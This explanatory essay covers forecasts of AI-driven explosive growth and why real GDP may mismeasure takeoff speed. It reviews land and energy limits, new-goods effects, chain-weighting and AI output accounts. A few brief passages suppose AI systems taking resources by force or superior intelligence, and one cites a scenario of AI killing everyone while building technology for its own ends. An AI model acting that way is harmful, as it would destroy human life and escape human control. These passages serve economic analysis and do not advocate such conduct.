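A fully automated economy would still need things it can't make more of. Davidson thinks one of the strongest objections to explosive growth is that an unforeseen bottleneck, such as slow experiments or the extraction of raw materials, could prevent it.

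Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the built-up area could grow 67-fold, since buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They also estimate that energy use could grow by three or four orders of magnitude before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough to increase energy use a hundredfold.

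If land use had to grow in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up all the habitable land in 16 years. That leaves time for growth to become explosive but not to stay explosive, unless the economy learns to produce more from the same land, as it often has in the past. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages of natural resources have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or mined more. They also note that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They therefore expect energy to be the eventual limit on the number of robots.

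Their estimate of how fast robots would be multiplying by then depends heavily on the starting point. In most industries, production must double between one and ten times before costs halve. For the economy as a whole the figure is about three, so they assume that the robots' growth rate doubles each time their number doubles three times. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. About 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, which would shorten the doubling time from a year to about nine hours.

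But humanoid robots are a tiny part of the economy now, and most of those 30 doublings would hardly affect output. If we apply the same rule to the economy's total energy use, which can grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, the doubling time falls from a year to between 2.5 and 5 weeks. More output per unit of energy would allow further acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots, which would also hold growth back.

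Fundamental physical limits such as the speed of light are much further away, and Erdil and Besiroglu find it very unlikely that such limits would stop growth from becoming explosive.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers can use. Erdil and Besiroglu think that such rules could delay explosive growth but would probably not prevent it. Better chips and software make AI cheaper to train each year, so enforcement would require increasing surveillance. The rewards for breaking the rules would also be enormous. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers still took machines, blueprints and workers abroad.

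The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep an advantage from rivals who wanted the machines, whereas an agreement to grow slowly would include all the major powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that one country could undo such an agreement by letting its factories multiply as fast as possible, since it would soon have most of the world's industry.

Investment takes time even without new rules, but Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and its results reduce growth only slightly in their models. They consider growth of 30% a year plausible for an economy with AI to help plan and build, since China has sustained about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%.

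A delay can lower the mature growth rate, even though that rate describes the economy after adoption is complete, because slower growth in the meantime also uses up land and energy. After 25 years at 30%, output would be about 700 times as large as today. If energy use had risen in proportion, most of the room for a thousandfold increase would already be gone, and growth might never reach the rate the technology could have supported. Davidson and Hadshar make the same point about robots, which would reach a lower maximum growth rate if the world were closer to its limits when they started to multiply.

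### Adding up the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections in all, each for its chance of preventing explosive growth:

| Unlikely to prevent it | Very unlikely to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Research harder than expected |
| Land, energy and other scarce inputs | Preference for human-made goods and services |
| Slow automation | Earlier technologies that didn't speed up growth |
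| Unreliable or misaligned AI | Fundamental physical limits |
| Errors in official statistics | |

Earlier technologies such as electricity and computers left growth per person in rich countries at about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that neither allowed an economy to turn its output into more workers.

Although they reject every objection individually, they think explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all human work. These views can be consistent, because if five independent objections each had a 13% chance of being right, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would prevent explosive growth. However, these objections aren't independent. Several need σ to be low, and AI that is very good at solving problems would find ways around many bottlenecks at once, so it is less likely that at least one objection succeeds. The other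 reason for caution is that every model here is applied to conditions far outside the data economists have used to test it.

In 2021, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was about 25%, rising to at least one in three if human-level AI arrived in time. He thought stagnation, in which world output takes some 50 years to double, was more likely, at about 40%. At the time, he was much less sure that such AI would arrive this century than he later became.

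### Trammell's forecast

Trammell's August 2026 forecast covers the whole range of peak growth rates. He thinks that full automation will probably happen and takes the octopus figure as a natural central case for it. His uncertainty is enormous, though. The middle half of his distribution runs from one to twelve orders of magnitude above today's growth rate. The doubling times this implies depend on the same ambiguity as the octopus argument:

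| Peak growth above today's 3% | Doubling time, as growth per year | Doubling time, as a continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 25 days | 12 minutes |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 10 days | less than a thousandth of a second |

Only the middle column describes an economy that could plausibly exist. Its range is less extreme than it sounds, with doubling times from about ten days to two and a half years. The difference between six and twelve orders of magnitude is only about two weeks in doubling time.

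That range applies if machines automate everything, or at least enough that people can readily substitute automated goods for the rest. Trammell also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply holds growth permanently below ten times today's rate. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks below that level anyway, for reasons that include regulation, slow adoption and a shift in spending towards new goods that grow more slowly. Together these make

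1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

So his median forecast is a peak of about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year, which happens to be Davidson's threshold.

Trammell's list of possible permanent bottlenecks includes natural resources, government, fast transport routes, historical artefacts, unspoiled beaches and the human touch. Natural resources used in production and some aspects of government could limit what the economy can make. The others limit growth only because people would spend more and more of their money on them. He points out that banning paid human labour and the rental of beaches and artefacts would make real GDP explode again, although nobody would be better off.

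## What real GDP measures when the goods change

Banning beach rentals could raise real GDP growth because of how statisticians combine different goods into one number. They can count apples and they can count computers, but they need a rule for adding the two. Most rich countries use chain-weighting, in which each good's growth counts in proportion to its current share of spending:

real GDP growth = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + … + σₙ*g*ₙ

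Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1, σ₁ is its share of all spending, and so on for the other goods. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, the increase adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Statisticians update the shares every year or quarter and multiply the results together to compare distant dates.

Nobody can make more unspoiled beaches, so their quantity has a growth rate of zero. If people spent most of their money on them, that zero would get most of the weight in the average used to calculate real GDP growth, and banning their sale would remove it from the average.

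### From fixed prices to a chain

Until 1996 the United States valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The Federal Reserve economist Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows how much the choice of year mattered by calculating American growth in 1998 at four different sets of prices:

| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
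| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US real GDP growth passed Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth in 1998. Much of the difference from growth measured at more recent prices comes from computers. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a more powerful machine counts as more computing. Computing power was very expensive in 1970, and by 1998 Americans were buying far more of it. Goods that get cheaper usually grow fastest, so an older base year gives the fastest-growing goods more weight.

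Chain-weighting avoids this problem by comparing only neighbouring years. American statisticians calculate growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. The result is called a Fisher index. When the time between measurements is very short, the Fisher index becomes the share-weighted formula above.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). People buy three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and they buy 15 units of brass and still three of apples. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. The Fisher index is √(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02, or growth of about 102%.

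### When growth matches welfare

Chain-weighted growth measures how much better off people are becoming if they all have the same unchanging preferences and if, at any given prices, rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good. Economists call preferences that meet the second condition homothetic. A utility function *U* can represent these preferences. It ranks combinations of goods by how much people want them, and it doubles when every quantity doubles.

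Trammell explains why the measure works under these conditions. Shoppers adjust their purchases until each good's price is proportional to its marginal utility, *U*ᵢ, the extra utility from one more unit. If *x*ᵢ is the quantity of good *i*, the products *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ add up to *U*, so good *i*'s share of spending is *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*U*. Then:

growth rate of *U* = Σ (*U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*U*) · *g*ᵢ = Σ σᵢ*g*ᵢ

The last expression is chain-weighted growth. *U* depends only on what people consume now, not on how the economy got there.

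In practice, spending shares change with income. Food takes up nearly all of a starving person's spending and almost none of a billionaire's. A good's contribution to measured growth therefore depends on how rich people are while its quantity is rising.

### A new good that slows growth

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, works through an economy in which full automation ends with slower growth than before. Everyone has the utility function

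*U* = ln(*x*₁) + *x*₂

An extra unit of good 2 always adds 1 to utility, while an extra unit of good 1 adds roughly 1/*x*₁, which shrinks as people get more of good 1.

At first only good 1 exists, and output grows by 2% a year. When *x*₁ reaches 1, a new technology automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. Two things then happen in turn:

1. Productivity in both industries grows by 30% a year, so the two goods always cost the same. Beyond one unit, good 1 adds less to utility than good 2 does, so people keep buying one unit of good 1 and spend the rest of their income on good 2. After about 16 years productivity is 67 times as high, and people consume 1 unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2. Real GDP has also grown 67-fold.
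2. Productivity in good 1 then doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price and its marginal utility both halve. People therefore go on spending exactly 1/67 of their income on it.

With a weight of 1/67, a good that grows by 100% a year adds 100%/67, or about 1.5%, to GDP growth. Nothing else is growing, so 1.5% is the growth rate of the whole economy. (The Fisher index gives 1.1%, because it also takes account of good 1's lower price at the end of each year.)

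If nobody had invented good 2, growth would have been 30% for 16 years and 100% after that. The table compares the two economies, with real GDP calculated with the Fisher index and set to 1 at the moment of automation.

| | With good 2 | Without good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP after 16 years | 67 | 67 |
| Real GDP ten years later | 75 | 69,000 |
| Utility after 16 years | 66 | 4.2 |
| Utility ten years later | 73 | 11 |

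People are much better off with good 2, although measured output ends up about 900 times smaller. To be as well off without good 2 after 16 years, they would need about 5 × 10²⁸ units of good 1. An economist who waited for the technology to mature before measuring growth might record 1.5% a year and conclude that automation had slowed the economy.

With the same two goods, real GDP can also depend heavily on the order of events. Suppose that productivity in good 1 doubles every year for the first ten years, while good 2 stays just too expensive to be worth buying. Real GDP rises 1,024-fold. Productivity in both industries then rises 67-fold, people spend the gains on good 2, and GDP rises another 67-fold, to about 69,000. People now have 1,024 units of good 1 and 66 of good 2. In the original order, they ended up with the same amounts of both goods, and the same tastes and technology, but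 GDP was 75.

In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell illustrated the general point with two imaginary histories of the United States. They are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that unless preferences are homothetic, stable and the same for everyone, you could get any figure for total growth by choosing the right order of events between the two dates. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". Anson Ho, the interviewer, thought this was a matter of wording, since the work done in moving an object can also depend on its route and physicists still call work a quantity. Ho is probably right about the word, but if takeoff speed depends on the route, two economies that end with the same technology and standard of living can have very different measured takeoff speeds.

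*Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, a satirical post, gives an extreme example of path-dependence. The prices and quantities of two goods change over four years and return exactly to their starting values, yet chained GDP rises 25-fold. This requires people to suddenly buy ten times as much of the expensive good at an unchanged price, so tastes or subsidies would have to swing back and forth. A commenter points out that traders could store the goods, buying at the low prices and selling at the high ones, which would flatten the cycle. Chained GDP probably drifts far less than this in real economies.

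### String quartets and the *Canterbury Tales*

Good 2 stops growing altogether in the 2025 example. In a version from 2026, Trammell gets a permanent slowdown from a new good that never stops growing. The economy produces only food, and the quantity of food rises by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and once they are established their quantity rises by 1% a year. The utility from each good approaches a ceiling:

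*u*(*c*) = *ū* + (*c* + *c̄*)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), with θ > 1

Here *c* is the amount consumed, *ū* is the ceiling on utility, θ sets how quickly people approach it, and *c̄* is a constant that makes the utility of consuming nothing equal to zero. As food becomes abundant, extra food is worth less and less, and people shift their spending to quartets. GDP growth falls from 5% a year towards 1% and stays close to 1%. With θ = 2, for example, spending on quartets eventually rises by about 4% a year relative to spending on food. When food and quartets each account for half of all spending, GDP grows by 3% a year. Fifty years later, quartets account for about 87% of spending, and GDP grows by 1.5% a year.

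Everyone has as much food as they would have had without music, and they have the music too. Yet real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented quartets. Trammell and Jones (2026) note in their slides *When GDP Misleads* that this gap can become arbitrarily large. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall still further, even though people would have the same food as in an economy that never had music.

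Semiconductors are a recent invention, and their output has grown much faster than that of musical performances, so it isn't obvious that new goods tend to grow slowly. Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods could still slow measured growth. Researchers have to spread their efforts over more products, and industries that improve with production experience improve slowly while a product is new, expensive and made in small numbers. In the simplest case, a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year if they all worked on one good, so with *n* goods growth is (5/*n*)% a year. Each invention then makes people better off but lowers the growth rate.

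GDP would still look reliable to economists living in that world. At any given time, countries with higher GDP would be more prosperous. Recessions would lower both GDP and living standards, and both would rise over the centuries. So the close historical relationship between GDP and prosperity is weak evidence that the faster-growing of two possible technological futures is better.

Another of Trammell's models is directly relevant to the 2021 project's assumption that an intelligence explosion would make economic growth roughly hyperbolic. In the model, productivity in each good grows hyperbolically until the good becomes free, and each good has its own date for this. Old stories such as the *Canterbury Tales* are already effectively free, since anyone can open as many digital copies as they want. By the time a story becomes free, readers have moved their spending to newer books.

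Let *i* be the time left until a good becomes free. With the utility function and budget that Trammell chooses, people buy only goods with *i* below 1, and for each of them:

- the quantity bought is −ln(*i*);
- that quantity grows at a rate of 1/(−*i* ln *i*);
- the good's weight in spending is −4*i* ln(*i*).

The growth rate multiplied by the weight is 4 for every good at every date. Measured GDP therefore grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time, or 4% a year if the unit is a century, even though production of each good accelerates towards infinity.

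Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been nearly constant since the demographic transition. He cites the economist James Bessen, who found that the share of GDP spent on important kinds of goods has tended to rise while they were becoming abundant and then fall once people had nearly enough. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, models an economy that introduces a constant number of new goods in each period. Official statistics can show steady growth in such an economy without any exponential increase in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. If these economists are right, the industrial era's steady growth, which Hanson treats as a growth mode, may partly reflect changes in what people buy.

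### Baumol's cost disease and free goods

Cost disease is named after the economist William Baumol. However productive car factories become, a string quartet still needs four players for the same half-hour. If people don't regard extra cars as a substitute for music, music takes up a growing share of their spending, and its slow growth has a growing effect on GDP growth.

People who apply this argument to AI are usually thinking of jobs that only humans can do, which are the weak links in models of automation. Others reply that machines will eventually do those jobs too. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on such jobs, because new goods can slow growth even if machines make everything. He calls this "Baumol after full automation".

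A more familiar complaint about GDP is that it leaves out the benefits of free products. People would pay a lot to keep their search engine, but they pay nothing for it, so it adds little to GDP. More generally, GDP omits consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. Economists know how to correct this in principle. For example, a project called GDP-B periodically asks people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Home cooking, leisure and better weather raise similar problems with similar solutions.

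These corrections would not change the results above. In Trammell's 2025 example, good 2 first appears at a price just high enough that nobody buys it, so there is no uncounted surplus at that moment, but growth still slows. Better surveys could make GDP an accurate measure of welfare only if preferences were homothetic, stable and the same for everyone.

### Would new goods really hold growth down?

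Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, called its argument "still basically Baumol". Riedel rewrote the example without invention or automation. Good 2 is available from the start, and productivity grows slowly for good 2 and quickly for good 1. With the same utility function, people buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, then move their spending to good 2, and GDP growth falls towards good 2's slow rate. Riedel attributed this slowdown to people's tastes, saw no particular reason for tastes to have this effect just when AI arrives, and concluded that past growth is a reasonable guide to the future.

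Trammell agreed that the two arguments are the same if good 2 had always been possible but too expensive, and he added new goods to the title of his post. He didn't accept that the timing would be a coincidence. A technology that can automate everything would probably also allow people to make things they would never otherwise have made. An economy that grows by 30% a year is also soon hundreds of times larger, and the shift in spending only has to happen at some point during that growth.

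Riedel's other objection is that some buyers will never have enough. They might want to explore the Andromeda galaxy or build "Jupiter brains" (planet-sized computers), and could always use more energy and materials. Their demand would keep real GDP growing quickly until it reached physical limits. The size of this effect depends on their share of spending. If they account for 1% of spending, their purchases get a weight of 1%, however fast those purchases grow. Their share might well increase, though, since people with unlimited ambitions have more reason to save and reinvest than people who are satisfied.

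Trammell would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the direct effect of automation on growth. New goods could add to that effect if machines are especially good at making them. In the Epoch AI interview, he thought it more likely than not that growth would reach about ten times its current rate within five decades, and he found it hard to believe that shifts in spending could keep growth near today's level indefinitely. But he takes seriously the possibility of a period in which the world changes dramatically while measured growth stays fairly ordinary.

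### Smooth growth and sudden technology

American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth found this hard to reconcile with the laptop, smartphone and internet connection on his desk. He guessed that in 1960 the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income, if anyone could have supplied it.

His explanation is that real GDP mainly measures the goods that technology has changed least. The price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion since 1960. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, so the growth of electronics since then hardly counts. Builders still produce housing much as they did fifty years ago, so it counts for a great deal.

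Wentworth argues that smooth GDP growth is almost no evidence of smooth technological progress. After a sudden jump in AI, something would still be scarce, such as paintings by the old masters, and would dominate GDP calculated at the new prices. He uses this against the common argument that the arrival of powerful AI should be smooth because output has grown smoothly through several technological upheavals.

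This argument is most convincing for GDP at fixed recent prices, but the United States and nearly all other rich countries now use chained GDP. Wentworth thinks the long-run picture is similar under chaining, but he accepts that a boom in one industry would raise chained growth for a few years, until the industry's prices had fallen far enough. In his apples-and-brass example, chained growth is 102%, nearly three times the figure at the new prices. A sudden advance in AI that affected half of what people buy would probably produce a visible jump in chained GDP, as long as people bought much more of the goods it made cheap.

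One commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argued that chained GDP measures welfare perfectly if people always spend the same fraction of their income on each good, even when a price falls by a factor of a trillion. On this view, GDP gives electronics a small weight because one more transistor is now worth very little to anybody. Wentworth replied that he was instead asking whether the GDP curve would look different if the electronics revolution had never happened. He thinks it would look almost the same, at least for goods whose prices fall by more than their consumption rises. With that condition, his claim seems right, and it is enough to undermine the argument that smooth GDP growth implies smooth AI progress.

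Another commenter imagined a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, sales at high prices add a lot to GDP. If it is cheap from the start, it adds very little, and GDP may fall as people stop paying for much of their health care. The commenter concluded that "in a way, GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption." This would also affect Christiano's test, which relies on the early, weaker versions of a technology showing up in world output.

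Wentworth suggested that old prices are a better guide to how strange the future will look to people today, since GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagreed. If somebody found a way next year to make caviar very cheaply and invented a car that runs on it, all that caviar would make GDP enormous at this year's prices, but the world would look much as it does now. Riedel made the same point with transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. At that price, the roughly 10²¹ that factories now make every year would be worth 10²⁴ dollars, nearly ten billion times the world's actual output.

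Old prices overvalue a good that has become common, because they were set when it was rare. As a commenter on Wentworth's post observed, a businessman in 1960 might have exchanged a hundred houses for one smartphone, but nobody would have given a hundred houses for each of the next hundred phones. Fixed prices remove path-dependence, since the same goods always have the same total value, but measured growth still depends on which year's prices are used. Growth for 1998 could be 4.5% or 37.4%, depending on that choice.

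### AI output that hardly shows in GDP

In the AI industry, quality-adjusted output is already growing much faster than spending. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the United States produced about $250 billion of AI output in 2025, about the same as the revenue of its airlines. In money terms, this was 145% more than in 2024. They estimate that quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,660% in 2025, after growing by 2,600% in 2024.

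Korinek and McKelvey begin with the electricity that AI data centres use. They work out how many hours the chips ran from the power consumption of each type, and value those hours at market rental rates, which gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. AI companies reveal little about how they use this computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes on training and research and half on inference, the running of finished models for users. They add 50% to the cost of inference to estimate what the companies earn from AI services.

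To turn this into a GDP, they treat the AI industry as an island that trades with the human economy. The island exports AI services and invests in new models, and it imports electricity and human labour:

| Item | 2025, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Human labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The quality adjustment accounts for most of the growth. For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey follow the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on benchmark tests. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) falls by about 97% a year. Answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of a given quality falls by less, about 94%, and a dollar buys 16 times as much. For training, they use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given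 level of performance by two-thirds every year. A chained Fisher index combines these figures with the growth in spending.

In 2023 dollars, this index puts American AI output in 2025 at $31 trillion, about the size of the entire US economy, but AI clearly had not doubled what Americans could consume. As with transistors, most of the increase comes from valuing something plentiful at prices from when it was scarce. Korinek and McKelvey also warn that nobody knows how well benchmark scores translate into economic value, and that people often use powerful models for trivial tasks. They think growth would still be extraordinary if they had overstated the gains in quality. That claim is plausible, since the raw amount of computing alone more than tripled in 2025.

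Several things keep this growth out of the headline figures. Businesses buy much of AI's output to make other products, and GDP counts only final products. A law firm's AI subscription, for instance, affects GDP only through the legal services the firm sells. Prices for a given quality fall almost as fast as output rises, so AI's share of spending stays small. Official statisticians are also much more cautious about quality, and regard a fall of 20% to 30% a year in the price of a technology as exceptional. They also record AI activity under dozens of industries.

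If all of the measured improvement in quality had passed directly into final goods, American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer these numbers as an upper bound and do not claim that official figures are currently far wrong. Economists who looked for uncounted growth from the internet found some, but too little to explain the weak productivity growth of the past two decades.

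They expect AI to be different if it becomes a substitute for workers in general. Semiconductors and the internet mostly helped people do their jobs, so the gains depended on how much people could do with them. Once employers compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's AI, that price may stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI output would then begin to appear in ordinary GDP, perhaps as a sudden takeoff, even though the industry's output had been multiplying for years.

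## Measuring output when machines are the producers and the buyers

Even if growth in AI output shows up in ordinary GDP, GDP will still be a measure designed for an economy organised around people. Korinek and McKelvey note that this design has suited nearly all of economic history. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows for the possibility that it stops working by referring to growth in the world economy or "the next closest thing". Knowing which parts of GDP would fail helps to identify that substitute.

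### What GDP takes for granted

A country's GDP is final consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports (van de Ven, 2022). The world as a whole has no foreign trade, so gross world product is consumption plus investment. Intermediate inputs are not counted separately, so a bakery's flour counts only as part of the bread.

Chain-weighting combines goods such as bread and robots into one measure of output by weighting each by its share of spending. That share depends on prices and is meant to reflect how much people value a little more of the good. Trammell points out that this works only if buyers take prices as given. A buyer large enough to push a price down pays less than the last unit is worth to it, so the good gets too little weight. This hardly matters for bread, but it would matter if one company bought most of the world's robots.

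Statisticians also need a rule about who can consume. The UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, lists households, governments, non-profit institutions serving households, and central banks, but not corporations. Another of the Division's draft chapters recognises two main types of economic unit: people in households, and legal or social entities such as companies. An AI is not a natural person, so it could presumably take part only through something like a company, which can't consume. If an AI-run company bought computing time to explore pure mathematics for no commercial reason, statisticians would have to record the purchase as an intermediate input or an investment.

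### Reinvesting nearly everything

Trammell defines real GDP as what real consumption would be if nobody saved. A new robot counts towards GDP under this definition because its makers could have produced something to consume instead.

Suppose each robot in his robot economy can produce one robot a year, or consumer goods of the same value, and the economy raises investment from 25% of output to 99%. Consumption immediately falls from 75% of output to 1%, while the continuous growth rate rises from 25% to 99%. Consumption takes about 4.4 years to recover, and by then GDP has grown 75-fold. After the switch, consumption and GDP grow at the same rate, so the mature growth rate is clear enough. But GDP becomes a doubtful measure of what people could consume. Real factories that make furnaces and gears can't switch to making holidays and dinners overnight, and nobody would know the prices of consumer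 goods that hardly anyone was buying.

Output also depends on demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, leaving the workers with no income. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 items, although the machines could produce 10,000.

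Imas also gives a numerical example in which demand determines output. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5%. Cheaper goods raise the spending that doesn't depend on income from 38 to 40. GDP then falls from 100 to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Keeping GDP at 100 would require businesses to invest more than half of all output, which Imas thinks is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments to make.

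Imas nevertheless considers negative growth unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want, automation would probably be gradual, and governments would respond. The example still shows that how fast the economy grows can be very different from how fast it could grow. The 2021 definition is based on actual growth.

Owners who have enough consumer goods might still want more machines, and that demand need not run out. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) goes further and models an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines". Its machines use resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, so there could be plenty of demand without human customers. They could get those resources by trading, or outside the market by force or superior intelligence. Korinek notes that they would not need to be conscious.

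### One owner and no prices

If a single AI or a state controlled all production and moved goods to where it wanted them, there would be no sales and therefore no market prices.

Statisticians value output that nobody sells by adding up what it cost to produce. Singh (2025) explains that the 2025 standard values central banks' services in this way. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that the method could badly undervalue AI in public services. If an office spends the same amount as last year but handles ten times as many claims, its output measured at cost has not grown. Applied to a whole economy, the method would leave out every gain from using inputs better, and it would not work without market prices for the inputs.

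In theory, a better method would be to use the planner's own trade-offs. An AI that allocates resources consistently must implicitly apply some exchange rate, which economists call a shadow price, between one more power station and one more chip factory. An AI whose goals never changed, and which wanted the same mix of goods at every scale, would meet the conditions for a well-behaved real GDP better than eight billion people do. But statisticians would have to learn the exchange rates from the AI, and the resulting growth rate would measure progress towards the AI's goals, whatever they were.

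### Machines as capital or as a population

Standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek replaces both with "entities" that absorb resources, supply labour or other services, and grow in number. In the Darden School of Business's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, he compares the food humans eat with the electricity machines use and says "the basic economic function is the same."

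In national accounts, GDP depends on whether robots are treated as capital or as consumers. Suppose power stations sell $100 billion of electricity to run robots, which make $150 billion of new robots. If the robots are capital, the electricity is an intermediate input and GDP is $150 billion. If they are a population that earns wages and spends them on electricity, the electricity is final consumption and GDP is $250 billion. The choice also affects GDP growth unless both industries grow equally fast. If robot output doubles while electricity output rises by half, GDP grows by 100% when robots are capital and by 80% when they are consumers.

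Official standards for now treat AI as capital. Coyle and Poquiz report that the 2025 standard makes it a distinct type of software. Korinek and McKelvey's accounts for an AI "island" are a step towards treating AI as an agent that produces output, though they still classify trained models as capital. Korinek and McKelvey expect the boundary between capital being used up and an agent producing output to become increasingly blurred.

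Measured growth also depends on whose purchases the price index tracks. In Korinek's model, the things people buy take more human labour to produce than the things machines use, so prices fall faster for machines. For example, if total spending rises by 5% in a year while prices stay flat for people and fall by 30% for machines, real growth is 5% using the price index for people and 50% using the one for machines.

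### Growth per head, and whose heads

Hanson's model of machine labour shows how much the choice of population can matter. In his main example, once machines do every job, output grows at a continuous rate of 45% a year and wages halve every two years along with computer prices. Wages in the model are proportional to output per worker, counting both humans and machines as workers, so output per worker also halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The number of workers must therefore grow at a continuous rate of about 80% a year (45% plus 35%).

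| | Continuous growth per year | After ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 45% | 90 |
| Output per human | 43.5% | 78 |
| Number of intelligences | 80% | 2,900 |
| Output per intelligence | −35% | 0.03 |

Output per human rises 78-fold in ten years, while output per intelligence, human or machine, falls by 97%. Economists who agreed about total output would report the greatest boom in history if they counted the machines as equipment, but a collapse in living standards if they counted them as people.

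Output per human is an average, so it doesn't show who gets the income. Hanson notes that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive. People could still become much richer if they kept a fixed share of all capital, including a claim on the machines' earnings. The growth rate in Hanson's analysis is the same whether the machines are property or are autonomous and pay off the debt that financed their construction.

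Averages can also hide deaths. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, ask how growth would look if the number of people mattered as well as how much each consumes. An earlier version by Adhami and colleagues gives the example of a catastrophe that kills 20% of a country's population and leaves each survivor's consumption unchanged. Consumption per person would not reflect this profound tragedy. They instead add population growth, multiplied by a factor for the value of life, to growth in consumption per person. Across countries since 1960, the factor averages nearly 3, so a 1% increase in population counts for about as much as a 3% increase in each person's consumption.

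Applying a factor of 3 to every intelligence in Hanson's economy would give welfare growth of about 200% a year (three times 80%, minus 35%). If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the factor would shrink as consumption fell and reach zero in under nine years, after which additional machines would have lives not worth living by this measure. Nobody knows whether any such factor applies to machines, or how little a machine could live on. The same economy can therefore have growth of −35%, 45% or 200%, depending on a moral judgement that GDP was not designed to include.

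### A world without people

Astral Codex Ten suggests that economic growth could describe takeoff even if AI killed everyone, provided someone could measure "in dollars" the technologies that AIs created for their own purposes. That condition would be hard to meet because, without households or governments, there would be no final consumption under the current rules, and GDP would consist entirely of investment that never leads to consumption. Trammell's definition also fails, because there would be nobody to consume the output if the machines stopped saving.

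The machines might trade with one another, and would then have prices and perhaps a GDP of their own. Even without trade, an observer could count the machines and measure their energy use. Baumann's measure of takeoff, AI's share of economic activity, would be 100% no matter how fast the machines' economy was growing.

### Physical substitutes

Energy use can be measured without prices, and it makes sense as a measure with or without people. Trammell recommends it for measuring how quickly civilisation uses its "cosmic endowment", meaning all the energy and matter it could ever reach. Coyle and Poquiz consider national electricity output a useful and easily measured indicator of AI use, at least for now. They expect future chips and models to be more energy-efficient, in which case energy use would understate AI's growth.

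Counting robots measures how fast the means of production are multiplying, rather than how much they produce. A simple count gives a clumsy prototype the same weight as a much better machine. A total that combines robots with mines, ships and power stations also requires some way to value them, which brings back the problem of prices.

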